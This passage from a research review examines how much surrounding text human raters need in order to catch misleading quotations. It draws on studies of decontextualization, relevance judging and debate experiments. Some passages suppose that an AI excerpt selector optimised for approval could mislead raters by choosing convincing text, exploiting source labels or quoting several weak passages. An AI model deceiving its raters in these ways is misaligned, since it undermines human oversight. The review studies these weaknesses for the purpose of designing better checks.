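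Most of the missing information was close by. In a pilot, the paragraph and the titles above it were enough for all but 10–20% of sentences, for which annotators needed the full article. The paragraphs averaged 695 characters, roughly 115 words, which take about half a minute to read. But Wikipedia is an easy case, because its authors write for people who know little about the subject. Choi and colleagues also left out plot summaries and the opening sentences of articles. They found news and fiction much harder in the pilot, and medical and mathematical articles harder than those on popular subjects.

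Scientific papers need much wider windows. Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) collected 289 excerpts, averaging 44 tokens, for *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*. Some excerpts cited other work. People had marked the others as support for answers to questions about a paper, which makes them close to what an AI system would quote. Only 20% could stand alone when rewritten using the surrounding paragraph and titles. Adding the abstract raised this to 50%, so the other half needed something from elsewhere in the paper or from outside it.

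Papers also took longer than Wikipedia when Newman and colleagues timed five computer scientists rewriting excerpts by hand, with averages of 299 and 88 seconds. Four of the five felt they had to read a paper's title, abstract and introduction first. Four also met chains of unfamiliar terms, where the explanation of one term used another that needed explaining. These times include writing, so a rater who only had to understand the excerpt would be faster, but would probably still take longer on papers.

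The jump from 20% to 50% suggests that a window need not be one continuous stretch of text. A designer can show the abstract alongside the excerpt even if they are thousands of words apart in the paper. Abstracts are also fairly short. In *MultiVerS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) tested a fact-checking model on three collections of scientific claims. Depending on the collection, between 73% and 88% of the claims fitted into 512 tokens together with the abstract that served as evidence. That is at most about 400 words, or 100 seconds of reading. Extending the paragraph by 400 words in both directions would add twice as much reading time and might explain less.

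Some references point to information outside the document. An excerpt may say that a system was tested "on the CALLHOME Spanish-English speech translation corpus [42]", and the corpus may be described only in the cited paper. A rater who needs that description won't find it in the citing paper, however much of the surrounding text they are shown.

All these percentages measure whether a reader can understand an excerpt, not whether it misleads. When an excerpt begins with "their", a careful rater will notice that something is missing and look for it or refuse to approve the claim. Pettifer's sentence about Station Road has no such sign of missing context, and would be among the 31% that need no change.

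### Rewriting the sentence instead of widening the window

Rewriting a sentence to stand alone could also replace a wide window, since the rater would read one clarified sentence instead of a paragraph. This is now an ordinary step in automated fact-checking. *Decontextualization* trained its models on thousands of human rewrites, whereas *Get the gist?* (2023) had language models do the task from a few examples. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes the rewriting step in a prompt for checking claims. The model may replace pronouns and abbreviations only with words from the question or the context, and must stop if the sentence still has more than one reasonable meaning.

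Readers seem to like the rewritten sentences. Choi and colleagues showed people answers to 150 factual questions and asked which of two presentations they preferred. The rewritten sentence beat the full paragraph by 850 votes to 456, with 234 indifferent, and beat the original sentence by 730 to 426. But the researchers told people to imagine searching on a small screen such as a phone, where short answers have an advantage, and did not ask them to decide whether the answer was faithful to its source.

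In a sample of 100, two of the researchers judged 67.5% of the best model's rewrites and 78.5% of the human rewrites to be correct and complete. That model dates from 2021, so a current one would presumably do better.

The main problem is what the task asks for, and better models wouldn't solve it. A rewrite has to preserve the sentence's meaning, but the formal definition counts only the preceding sentences as context, so the model doesn't have to add a qualification that comes afterwards. The rewritten Station Road sentence might name the town and still report the fall in collisions without mentioning the single winter or the new speed limit. Given what Athar and Teufel found about criticism, the definition excludes the side of the sentence where a correction is more likely to appear.

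Rewriting can even remove the words that show raters a sentence is part of a longer argument. One of the permitted edits, which occurred in 3.5% of a sample of 200 sentences, deletes linking words such as "therefore" or "for instance" that make sense only in context. Without its opening "for instance", a sentence looks self-sufficient to a rater.

A rewritten sentence is no longer a verified quotation. Newman and colleagues deal with this by requiring that readers can see every change, with additions in square brackets. Software could then match the words outside the brackets against the source, but the rater would have to trust whatever wrote the additions.

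### Negations, hedges and misattributions

These studies give only indirect evidence of how many words separate a quotation from the negation, hedge or change of speaker that would correct it. None of them records that distance, and the evidence differs for the three kinds of error.

**Negation.** For grammatical reasons, a "not" is usually in the same sentence as the words it reverses, so showing raters the full sentence restores it and adds only a few words. The exceptions are sentences that a later sentence rejects as a whole, and none of the corpora provides a count of those.

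In the reversals that do appear in the data, the quotation is intact and the claim contradicts it. One of the real errors in *How Are Citations Wrong?* is a paper's claim that earlier researchers had not observed a certain protein in the guts of mice. According to the source, the gut protein was most abundant in the colon. A rater could catch this from the excerpt. The two contradictions among the 7,049 clinical claims were also between a claim and its quotation. That study gives no rate for dropped negations, because an excerpt cut to leave out its "not" would have counted as full support.

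**Hedges** can be in the sentence, just after it or much farther away. The Korean expert's "might" and "if" were both in the sentence. Wadden and colleagues describe more distant limits, where an abstract states a finding in one sentence and the population or condition it applies to in another. In their example, one sentence reports no evidence for discouraging the use of ibuprofen, and only another part of the abstract shows that this concerns COVID-19. They do not measure how far away such limits usually are.

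If hedges were distributed like criticism, showing raters the full sentence around a quote would reveal about a quarter of them, and showing the next four sentences would reveal most of the rest. Hedges may well be closer than that, because an author who wants protection from being wrong has a reason to put "may" in the claim itself, but a reason to delay when criticising a colleague. A limit stated once in a methods section would follow neither pattern and could be thousands of words from the result it applies to.

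**Misattribution.** Medical reviewers have counted one form of misattribution, the secondary quotation, which credits a finding to a paper that was only reporting someone else's work, such as a review article. Baethge and Jergas estimate from 18 studies that 5.3% of quotations are secondary. The correcting text is usually the reference mark that leads to the original work. It may come directly after the finding or at the end of the sentence or paragraph, though Baethge and Jergas advise against placing it at the end. A sentence or paragraph window would often expose the error, provided the system keeps reference marks when it cleans the text. The rater would also have to care which paper is credited, since the finding itself may be reported accurately.

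In the kind of misattribution Pettifer's report describes, an author sets out someone else's argument and disowns it later. The studies don't measure how often this happens or how far the disavowal is from the argument. Choi and colleagues' pilot suggests that the distance will vary by genre, because the context a sentence depends on was much more complicated in news and fiction than in an encyclopedia. Writers also speak in other people's voices most often in those two genres.

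## Reader studies comparing excerpts with full documents

Surrounding text that corrects a misleading quotation helps only if the rater reads it and acts on it. Most experiments that vary how much text people see come from research on search engines, where people judge whether a document is relevant to a topic. This research can require thousands of judgments, so researchers have often tried showing people a short extract instead of the full document. Their results are a good guide to reading time but are harder to apply to misleading quotations, because someone can correctly judge that a document is relevant and still misunderstand its conclusions.

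### How much context people ask for

In *What Makes a Good Answer?* (2003), Lin, Quan and colleagues gave 32 students a question-answering system that could show just the answer, the sentence it came from, the paragraph, or the whole document. When it showed a paragraph or document, the system highlighted the sentence with the answer.

In the first half of the experiment, the students judged 18 answers to fairly obscure questions, such as when the Rosenberg trial took place. They first saw only the answer and a label describing its source as trusted, biased or unknown. They could then accept the answer, reject it or click to see the next larger window of text. They chose to see less than a paragraph on average for sources labeled trusted, and at least a paragraph for the others. They accepted nearly 98% of the answers labeled trusted and about 90% of the rest.

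Every answer was correct and came from the same encyclopedia. The experiment could therefore measure how much text people want before they accept an answer, but not whether the text helps them catch a wrong one. The only mistake the students could make was to reject a correct answer. They did so more often when the label was "biased" or "unknown", even though the text was the same.

The labels also changed how much the students checked, and a selector could exploit this. If raters open less context for reputable sources, they will scrutinize a misleading sentence from a respected journal less than one from a personal website.

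The students liked the paragraph best and the bare answer least. Many said a sentence added little to the bare answer. "He was born on March 14, 1879" doesn't help much if the reader can't see who "he" is. Most of the Wikipedia sentences Choi and colleagues later studied needed rewriting for similar reasons.

In the second half, the students had to answer sets of questions as fast as they could, and the experimenters set how much text appeared around each answer. When a set had several questions on one topic, such as Marilyn Monroe's real name, birthplace, and dates of birth and death, students who saw whole documents typed fewer than half as many queries as those who saw bare answers. They were evidently finding other answers in the surrounding text, but they did not finish significantly faster or slower.

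So people do read around an answer when they are looking for something specific. A rater checking a quotation has a vaguer task, because the text that would correct the impression it gives could be anything and usually isn't there.

### When the full page changes the verdict

In *Less is Less* (2022), Kazai, Mitra and colleagues asked experienced judges at Microsoft to rate about 12,000 pairs of a search query and a web page. Each judge first used the page's address, title and snippet (the short extract Bing displays under a result) to rate its relevance on a five-point scale. The judge then opened the page and rated it again.

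Kazai and colleagues count the snippet as insufficient whenever the judge either changed the rating or needed the page to confirm it, which happened in 48% of cases. The judge changed the rating in 59% of these cases, or about 28% of all pairs. In about 20% of all pairs, the judge wanted the page but kept the same rating. The 48% therefore measures how often people benefit from more text, and the 28% measures how often it changes their decision.

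When judges changed a rating, their first rating had been too high in 54% of cases and too low in 46%. Across all the pairs, about 15% of first ratings were too high and 13% were too low. If raters of quotations behaved similarly, showing them little context would cause nearly as many rejections of good claims as approvals of bad ones.

The judges also had to highlight the part of the page that explained why seeing it had helped. In 72% of the overestimates they couldn't find anything to highlight, usually because a word from the query did not appear on the page. The judges therefore recognized more than half of all overestimates because something was missing. In these cases, as with citations to sources that never mention the claim, a wider excerpt can't reveal a correcting sentence because there isn't one. Software can find missing words much faster than a person can, and Kazai and colleagues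 suggest telling searchers which of their query words a page lacks.

By contrast, when judges had underestimated a page from its snippet, they could usually point to the text that had changed their minds. If they couldn't, the page often contained a video or something else that a snippet cannot display.

One result seems to count against longer extracts. Kazai and colleagues fitted a statistical model to see which features of a query and page were associated with a changed rating, and found that the longer the snippet, the more likely judges were to have rated the page too highly at first. A longer snippet might give a page more chances to look convincing. But Bing chose the snippets' lengths, so long ones may have been more common for the kinds of query or page that people tend to overrate. The model accounted for several such features, but it can't have covered all of them.

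Bing also chooses a snippet's text to match the query, whereas a wider window around a quotation shows whatever the author wrote next, including any correction. The finding is therefore more a reason for caution about systems that choose long quotations than about designers showing more text around short ones.

Kazai and colleagues offer two possible reasons why overestimates outnumbered underestimates. Judges may have looked for confirmation of what they expected, or website owners may have written pages to look more relevant in search results than they are. They did not test either explanation.

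Seeing the page raised agreement among judges from 0.44 to 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But the judges always saw the snippet first, and they may have been reluctant to change a rating they had just given. Judges who saw only the page might have disagreed with the snippet ratings more than 28% of the time.

### How long readers spend

Several experiments timed people as they judged relevance from shorter and longer texts. SUMMAC, a 1998 US government test of summarising software, collected the most judgments (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999, *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation*). Professional information analysts read newspaper articles or summaries of them, and most of the summaries consisted of passages copied from the article. *Accurate user directed summarization from existing tools* (Sanderson, 1998) gives separate figures for one of the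 programs in SUMMAC, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Later experiments used students and other volunteers. *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) tested 48 people, and *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, 2019) tested 50. The table also includes times from *Human performance and retrieval precision revisited* (Smucker and Jethani, 2010), as reported in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, Cormack and colleagues, 2018).

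| Study | Shorter text | Seconds per judgment | Seconds with the full document | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mani and colleagues | Summary of any length | 33 | 59 | 1.8 |
| Mani and colleagues | Summary of at most a tenth of the article | 20 | 59 | 3.0 |
| Sanderson | One passage, a tenth of the article | 24 | 61 | 2.5 |
| Smucker and Jethani | Summary | 15.5 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Rahbariasl | One paragraph | 10.6 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
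| Zhang | One paragraph | 22.7 | 56.8 (article optional) | 2.5 |

The analysts in SUMMAC spent less time on full documents than it would take to read them through. The articles ran from 300 to 2,700 words. Even the shortest would take 75 seconds at the average reading speed of about 4 words a second, but the analysts averaged 59 seconds to read an article and decide. They must have skimmed, or stopped once they had seen enough. The time formula in the model above assumes that raters read everything, and it gives 260 seconds for a 1,000-word window.

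Raters judging relevance can stop once they find one relevant passage, but raters checking a quotation can't stop early with the same confidence, because a correction could be in the last line. A designer who displays whole documents can therefore expect raters either to spend about a minute on each and leave much of the text unread, or to read it all and take several times longer than the people in these experiments did.

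Skimming tools might not help raters much in finding corrections. Zhang's participants could choose words to highlight in the text, and 86% rated this feature useful. A rater who highlights the key words of a claim will quickly find text on the same subject, but a correction such as Pettifer's "I do not accept it" contains no word that a rater would think to highlight.

Rahbariasl's times are much shorter than the others because each judgment had a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds, after which the text disappeared. Raters spent about 9 seconds on either a paragraph or a full article with the 15-second limit, but 13 seconds on a paragraph and 21 on a full article with the 60-second limit. The extra time raters spend on a full article therefore depends on how much time they think they have.

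Differences between raters may matter more than how much context they see. Rahbariasl describes an experiment by Jianqiang Wang in which eight students judged documents for legal relevance. Their speeds ranged from 13 to 83 documents an hour, and Wang found no clear link between speed and accuracy.

A shorter text doesn't always save time. In another part of SUMMAC, analysts had to assign each article to one of five categories or to none, and the software that wrote the summaries was not given the categories. Analysts took 43 seconds per article with summaries of unrestricted length, the same as with the full text. An extract that doesn't address the reader's question may take longer to understand.

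### What readers miss with less text

Mani and colleagues measured accuracy in SUMMAC by comparing the analysts' decisions with those of assessors at TREC, an annual US evaluation of search systems, who had read the full articles. Analysts who read the full text agreed with the assessors 66% of the time, compared with 63% for those with summaries of any length and 58% for those with the shortest summaries.

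Only the second drop was statistically significant on the paper's own measure of accuracy. Mani and colleagues conclude that summaries can nearly halve reading time without a significant loss of accuracy. But each analyst in this part of the test judged 960 summaries and only 20 full articles, and a difference had to reach 0.10, on a score of about 0.67, to count as significant, so the test could have missed a real loss of several hundredths.

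The direction of the errors is more informative than their number:

| Text shown | Relevant articles marked irrelevant | Irrelevant articles marked relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% of decisions | 8% |
| Summary of any length | 28% | 8% |
| Summary of at most a tenth | 35% | 7% |

With less text, the analysts overlooked more relevant articles but did not accept more irrelevant ones. Smucker and Jethani's readers seem to have erred in the same direction, because they were less likely to mark a summary relevant than a full document. Sanderson's program picked out the passage with the most words from the topic, and analysts who read only that passage found 75% as many relevant articles as they would have with the full text.

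Where an excerpt comes from in a document can matter more than its length. Before SUMMAC, Sanderson and a colleague tested the program on 1,000 articles. They identified 69% of the relevant articles from the best-matching tenth of each article, but only 32% from the opening tenth. For example, an article about a fire in the Oakland hills was relevant to a topic on the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, but it began with a helicopter reseeding the burnt ground and mentioned the agency's payments to victims only much later.

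Showing raters the beginning of a source alongside the excerpt may help less with news stories than with scientific papers. Newman and colleagues found that abstracts explain many excerpts from papers, but an abstract covers the whole paper. The opening of a news story covers the main event, so it may not explain an excerpt if the AI system is quoting a side issue.

Rahbariasl found no loss of accuracy from shorter text. People judged 72% of articles correctly from a paragraph and 70% from the full article, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They recognised 68% of the relevant articles from the paragraph and 63% from the full text, a statistically significant difference.

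Readers used the evidence less well when they saw the full article, even though it contains the paragraph. In terms of the model, F was the same for both texts, but r, the chance of noticing what matters, was lower for the full article. Lack of time is probably not the whole reason, because even with the 60-second limit, people recognised 66% from the paragraph and 62% from the full article, and they used only about a third of the time available for the full article.

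Rahbariasl, though, chose the paragraphs with a program trained on the same official relevance judgments that were used to score participants' answers. A program without those judgments would presumably choose worse paragraphs.

The proportion of relevant documents in an experiment can also affect how people judge them. In Smucker and Jethani's study, people recognised a smaller share of the relevant documents when most of the list was relevant. For this reason, Rahbariasl made half the articles relevant. In a real rating task, most quotations may be fair, so raters' accuracy may differ from their accuracy on an evenly balanced test.

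### An hour of judging paragraphs or articles

Zhang measured how much relevant material each of 50 participants could find in an hour when searching 1.8 million *New York Times* articles on a given topic. A program displayed the paragraph it ranked most likely to be relevant, then updated the ranking after the participant judged it. Some versions of the program showed only the paragraph and the article's title and date, while others added a button that opened the full article. Each participant used both kinds, on different topics, and Zhang asked them to work as fast as they could without losing accuracy.

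The table gives the averages for the versions without a search engine. An article counts as truly relevant if the official TREC assessors judged it relevant.

| | Paragraph only | Paragraph with optional article |
|---|---|---|
| Articles marked relevant in an hour | 97.9 | 58.3 |
| Of these, truly relevant | 42.3 | 26.5 |
| Share of all relevant articles found (recall) | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Share of marked articles truly relevant (precision) | 0.45 | 0.50 |
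| Precision over lists of equal length | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Participants who saw only paragraphs worked 2.5 times as fast and found 1.6 times as many relevant articles. Their overall precision was lower mostly because they got further down the ranking, where relevant articles are rarer and harder to recognise. The last row corrects for this by comparing only the first articles people marked on each topic, and the difference almost disappears.

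Precision doesn't count the relevant articles that people saw and rejected. People with paragraphs only saw an average of 58.7 relevant articles and recognised 42.3 of them (72%), while people who could open the article saw 33.1 and recognised 26.5 (80%). Some of that gap may again come from the harder items further down. Zhang also calculated a standard measure of how well people tell relevant from irrelevant items, regardless of how readily they judge items relevant. Averaged over versions with and without search, it rose from 1.01 to 1.19 when people could open articles, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

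Seeing the full article probably did make individual verdicts somewhat better, but paragraphs worked better overall because people could give many more verdicts. When participants could open the full article, they were also more lenient about marking something relevant, and this shift was statistically significant. A longer text offers more places to find something on topic. Raters of quotations could become more lenient in the same way if they read the surrounding text for further support rather than for corrections.

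Zhang's participants pressed the button to open the article for 73% of their verdicts, so it saved little time compared with showing everyone the article. They typically read the paragraph for about 12 seconds first. A verdict then took 53 seconds on average if they opened the article and 13 if they didn't. The rater in the model, by contrast, opens the context only for suspicious excerpts.

When Zhang asked participants which version they preferred, 48% chose the one with both full articles and a search engine, although participants found the most with paragraphs alone. People may not prefer the amount of context that gives the best results, which is a reason to be cautious about the students' preference for paragraphs in Lin and colleagues' study.

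Paragraphs had less of an advantage when participants also had a search engine. Recall was then 0.25 with paragraphs and 0.23 with optional articles. Participants spent about 40% of their time searching, and each verdict they reached that way took a minute or more, so the speed of judging paragraphs mattered less.

Researchers use relevance judgments to rank search systems, much as a developer might use ratings to compare versions of an AI model. Zhang ranked the systems entered in TREC 2017 by the participants' judgments and compared the result with the official ranking. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, judgments from paragraphs alone scored 0.70 and those made with the option of reading the full article scored 0.52, though the margins of error overlap. For a third set of judgments, participants read 60 articles per topic in full, which Zhang had sampled in advance. This set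 scored 0.62 and took about 50 minutes. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain as much from choosing carefully which answers to rate as from changing how much context raters see.

An even shorter text might be enough for this kind of work. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues simulated a reader who sees only one sentence from each document. This reader found about as many relevant documents per verdict as one who judged whole documents. But the researchers produced many of the sentence verdicts with software and rules of thumb, and no one read the sentences under test conditions. The simulation is evidence that one well-chosen sentence usually contains enough to identify a document's topic. It is less clear that people would recognise the topic from that sentence, given what Lin and colleagues' students said about single sentences.

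### Judging relevance and judging support

Kazai and colleagues found snippets insufficient almost half the time, while Rahbariasl found that a paragraph was at least as good as the full article. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the studies asked people to judge.

At TREC, a document counts as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant. Reading more of the document can therefore change a "no" to a "yes", but it can't overturn a correct "yes". This explains why the analysts in SUMMAC missed more relevant articles with short summaries but accepted no more irrelevant ones.

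A quotation supports a claim only if nothing else in the source takes the support away, so showing a reader more text can change the answer from "yes" to "no". Suppose an excerpt from Pettifer's report reads "the new lamps reduced collisions on Mill Road" but omits the "do not" that negates those words in the source. A reader can still correctly judge that the report is relevant to street lighting and road safety. But the excerpt would mislead a reader asked whether the report supports the claim that the lamps reduced collisions.

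The good results for short extracts therefore don't carry over to checking for misquotation. The most important error in that task is approving a bad quotation, and the TREC rule makes the equivalent error rare. Sanderson warned that summaries might be less useful if relevance were defined differently.

Kazai and colleagues' task is a closer match. Their judges rated how relevant a page was as a whole, so seeing the rest of the page could raise or lower a rating, and it did both about equally often. They also used a five-point scale, so small changes of mind counted as revisions. Such changes would not have shown up in Rahbariasl's study, where participants could only choose between relevant and irrelevant.

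Even so, a page can be highly relevant to a query and still contradict the snippet. Someone searching to find out whether brighter lamps reduce collisions would find Pettifer's report useful, including the parts about how weak the evidence is. Neither the 48% nor the 28% estimates how often context would expose a misleading quotation.

The studies also measure success differently. Rahbariasl reports accuracy per item, as do Mani and colleagues, while Zhang's main result is output per hour. Overlooking an article does little harm in Zhang's task because the system soon supplies another, so the result is a poor guide for a developer who will train a model on every verdict.

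Raters disagree about relevance even when they see the full text, which makes small effects of removing context hard to detect. When several SUMMAC analysts read the same full articles, their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dropped negations would be easier to study, since an experimenter can introduce them deliberately and know the right answer for each item.

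None of these experiments used excerpts chosen to deceive. The programs in SUMMAC and at Waterloo were designed to select the text that would best help a reader decide, and Lin and colleagues' system always had the right answer. A selector designed to win approval would choose text that convinces the rater, and it would also control what the rater reads first. Rahbariasl cites work by George Buchanan and Fernando Loizides, who found that people form an impression of a document's relevance at first sight and spend any further time looking to confirm it. A rater who treats a quotation this way could read a whole page around it and still overlook the sentence that corrects it.

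## Time-limited judging of long stories with quoted excerpts

Answering questions about a story's meaning resembles checking a quotation more than judging relevance does, because a reader can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Several experiments gave people such questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. Some also gave them excerpts that other people had picked as evidence for each answer.

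### Questions that skimming doesn't answer

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and take about 15 minutes to read. Professional writers read each text in full, wrote four-option questions about it, and earned a bonus for difficult ones.

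To find the hard questions, the researchers gave each question to five people who had not read the text. They had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for words, and another 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared. A question counts as hard if most of them got it wrong but people without a time limit could answer it. Half the questions are hard by this test. When three people read a text without a time limit, their majority answer was right for 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

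The time limit keeps the rater from getting to know the source, while readers without a limit provide a reliable answer to check the rater's verdict against. A rater is in much the same position when an AI system quotes a 200-page report. Paid raters also hurry without a time limit. In *Pander Score* (2026), 99 raters judged items with a median length of 340 words, which would take about 82 seconds to read. The software made them wait at least a quarter of the estimated reading time, but the median rater spent only 49 seconds.

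Pang and colleagues also asked the unhurried readers how much of the text each question required:

| Context needed | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 26% of ratings | 19% |
| A long paragraph or two | 52% | 55% |
| At least a third of the text | 22% | 26% |

These ratings are rough, since readers often disagreed about the same question. But hard questions seem to need only slightly more context than easy ones. They are probably hard to answer in 45 seconds because readers have to find the right paragraph and interpret it. *L-Eval* (2023), which reused 202 of the questions to test language models, likewise found that extracted paragraphs were enough to answer most of them.

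Pang and colleagues argue that the questions require the full text. They gave language models about 300 words from each text, choosing the sentences that best matched the correct answer, and the best model still scored 15 points below people. But these were 2021 models, and a weak model can fail even when given the right sentences. The sentences also came from throughout the text, so the models saw them without their surrounding paragraphs.

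### Excerpts that lead into the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used these stories to test whether evidence for two competing answers helps a hurried judge. They reduced each question to the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. For each answer, a writer who had read the story wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and chose one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge picked a wrong one they had defended, so they had good reason to choose misleading excerpts.

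The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could read the question for as long as they liked, and then had 90 seconds with the story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with excerpts for both answers, or the story with both excerpts and arguments. Each judge worked under different conditions but never on the same question twice.

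When a judge clicked on an excerpt, the interface scrolled to it in the story and highlighted it. Judges had the whole story as context in all three conditions, so the experiment cannot show how they would do with only the excerpts.

The published accuracies are split by how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
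|---|---|---|---|
| People with 45 seconds | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who had read the whole story | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

About half the questions belong in the last row, so the excerpts must have raised overall accuracy by between 5 and 8 points. They also reduced the median time from 69 seconds to 54. Adding the arguments increased the median time to 57 seconds and lowered accuracy in every row, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

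Judges were always shown the necessary text (F was 1 in the model above), so the excerpts must have helped by raising r, the chance that judges notice and use it. In 90 seconds a person can read about 360 words, less than a tenth of a typical story, so it matters a lot which part they read.

It is less clear that judges read much around the excerpts. The two answers came with about five excerpts in total. If most were near the maximum length, reading them all would take about 50 seconds, nearly all of the median judge's time. Parrish and colleagues don't report how often judges clicked through to the story. In a follow-up survey, judges who said they read the excerpts were more accurate than those who said they didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of the 91 respondents said they had come to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

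When judges saw excerpts but no arguments, each additional excerpt for an answer raised the share of judges who chose it by 2.8 points, compared with judges who saw only the story. Part of this effect may be justified, since a correct answer may have more evidence to quote. But a selector could also exploit it by quoting three weak passages instead of one.

### From one minute to five

Before the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues tried different time limits with a smaller group of judges. Judges had 60 seconds per question in the first round, 90 seconds for half the questions in the second, and 120 seconds for half in the third. They report that the limit made "virtually no difference", and that judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Extra time helped most when judges had only the story, perhaps because they spent it looking for passages that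 the excerpts would have given them.

Accuracy must still rise at some point beyond two minutes, but the pilot can't show where. Two minutes is enough to read only about an eighth of a typical story, and people who read the whole text did far better, even though they had four answers to choose from.

In a later experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges five minutes per judgment. They hired 32 freelancers and kept the more accurate half. The judges always had the story and the excerpts, and sometimes also saw arguments followed by counter-arguments. They could abstain. Before any counter-arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

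Without arguments, the judges who had five minutes were wrong 17.1% of the time and abstained 8% of the time, so they were right in 81% of the cases they decided. Judges who had the same kind of material for only 90 seconds were right 72–74% of the time. But the extra time may have contributed little to the difference, because the researchers had selected the five-minute judges for accuracy and let them abstain from questions they found difficult.

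The pilot for this experiment is the closest anyone has come to expanding the context from excerpts to the full text. The 32 judges first answered from the excerpts alone or from excerpts and arguments, with no time limit and no access to the story. They answered again after seeing counter-arguments or further excerpts, and a third time after viewing the story for up to five minutes. Comparing their answers before and after they saw the story would show how much the surrounding text helped. Parrish and colleagues used the final answers to select judges and pay the writers, but report no accuracy figures for any stage.

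The more accurate half of the judges took a median of 73 seconds for the first answer, 56 for the second and 117 for the third. Most of these judges stopped well before the limit and left most of the story unread, since a person can read only about 470 words in 117 seconds. They had already seen the excerpts and were probably checking a few particular points.

More text around an excerpt would not always help, even if the judge read it. One question in the experiment is about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them to bounty hunters. The writers on both sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The second answer is wrong because the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge could find this out much faster by searching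 for "bounty" than by reading the pages around the quotation.

### What haste does to verdicts

Rahbariasl varied the time limit and the amount of text independently, so the experiment can separate their effects, though only on judgments of relevance. The time limit mostly affected how many irrelevant articles people accepted:

| Text shown | Measure | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
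| Full article | Irrelevant articles accepted | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| One paragraph | Irrelevant articles accepted | 31% | 27% | 24% |
| Full article | Relevant articles recognised | 64% | 63% | 62% |
| One paragraph | Relevant articles recognised | 71% | 66% | 66% |

With less time, people accepted more irrelevant articles. The increase was about the same whether they saw a paragraph or the full article, and text length itself made almost no difference to how many irrelevant articles they accepted. The effect of the time limit is hard to see in overall accuracy, which rose only from 70% at 15 seconds to 72% at 60 seconds.

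If raters of quotations respond to time pressure in the same way, a tight deadline would make them approve more misleading excerpts. A shorter text saves time without this effect, at least when a program has chosen a good paragraph. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), the published version of the 60-participant experiment, reports that people found short summaries with a 60-second limit the easiest and most pleasant combination.

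When a time limit seems to improve judgments, the reason may be that it makes raters look for longer. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that online workers judged relevance best when they had 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives a full account of the experiments and shows that the largest improvement came when workers had to wait until the time was up before answering, which for most of them meant looking at the document for longer than they would have chosen.

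With no time limit, the median worker took 13 seconds, and about four in five judgments by US workers took less than 32 seconds. Agreement with earlier judgments by trained students was 0.50 for US workers (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A 30-second maximum, which let workers answer early, gave 0.47 on the same documents. When workers had to wait the full 30 seconds, agreement rose to 0.61. Limits of 3 and 7 seconds were usually too short, and many workers answered only after the text had disappeared.

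A minimum reading time might therefore help raters of quotations more than a maximum would. It would have to suit the length of the window, and it cannot make raters read, as the skimming in *Pander Score* suggests. Maddalena also found lower agreement on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light, and warns that time limits may suit general topics better.

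More raters can compensate for haste to some extent. In one part of Maddalena's experiments, different numbers of workers shared a total of about 150 seconds of reading time per document. Among US workers, majority verdicts from 25 people with 6 seconds each and from six people with 25 seconds each agreed equally well with the earlier judgments (0.54 in both cases). Hurried people overlook different things, so some of their errors cancel out. But if the context window ends just before the sentence that corrects an excerpt, none of the raters see that sentence, and a majority vote will probably repeat the error.

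### Marked evidence and wrong answers

The excerpts in the 90-second experiment pointed judges to evidence for both answers, whereas an ordinary AI answer comes only with evidence that supports it. Marking such one-sided evidence seems to help people confirm good answers more than it helps them catch bad ones.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models highlight facts in a question and the parts of the answer that relied on them. People checking the answers under a time limit took an average of 47 seconds with highlights and 62 without. With highlights, they were better at recognising correct answers but also more likely to accept wrong ones. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights evidence in place on a web page, much as clicking on an excerpt did for Parrish and colleagues' judges. The extension cut the average checking time from 73 seconds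 to 67, but the time for incorrect answers barely changed, at 76 and 77 seconds.

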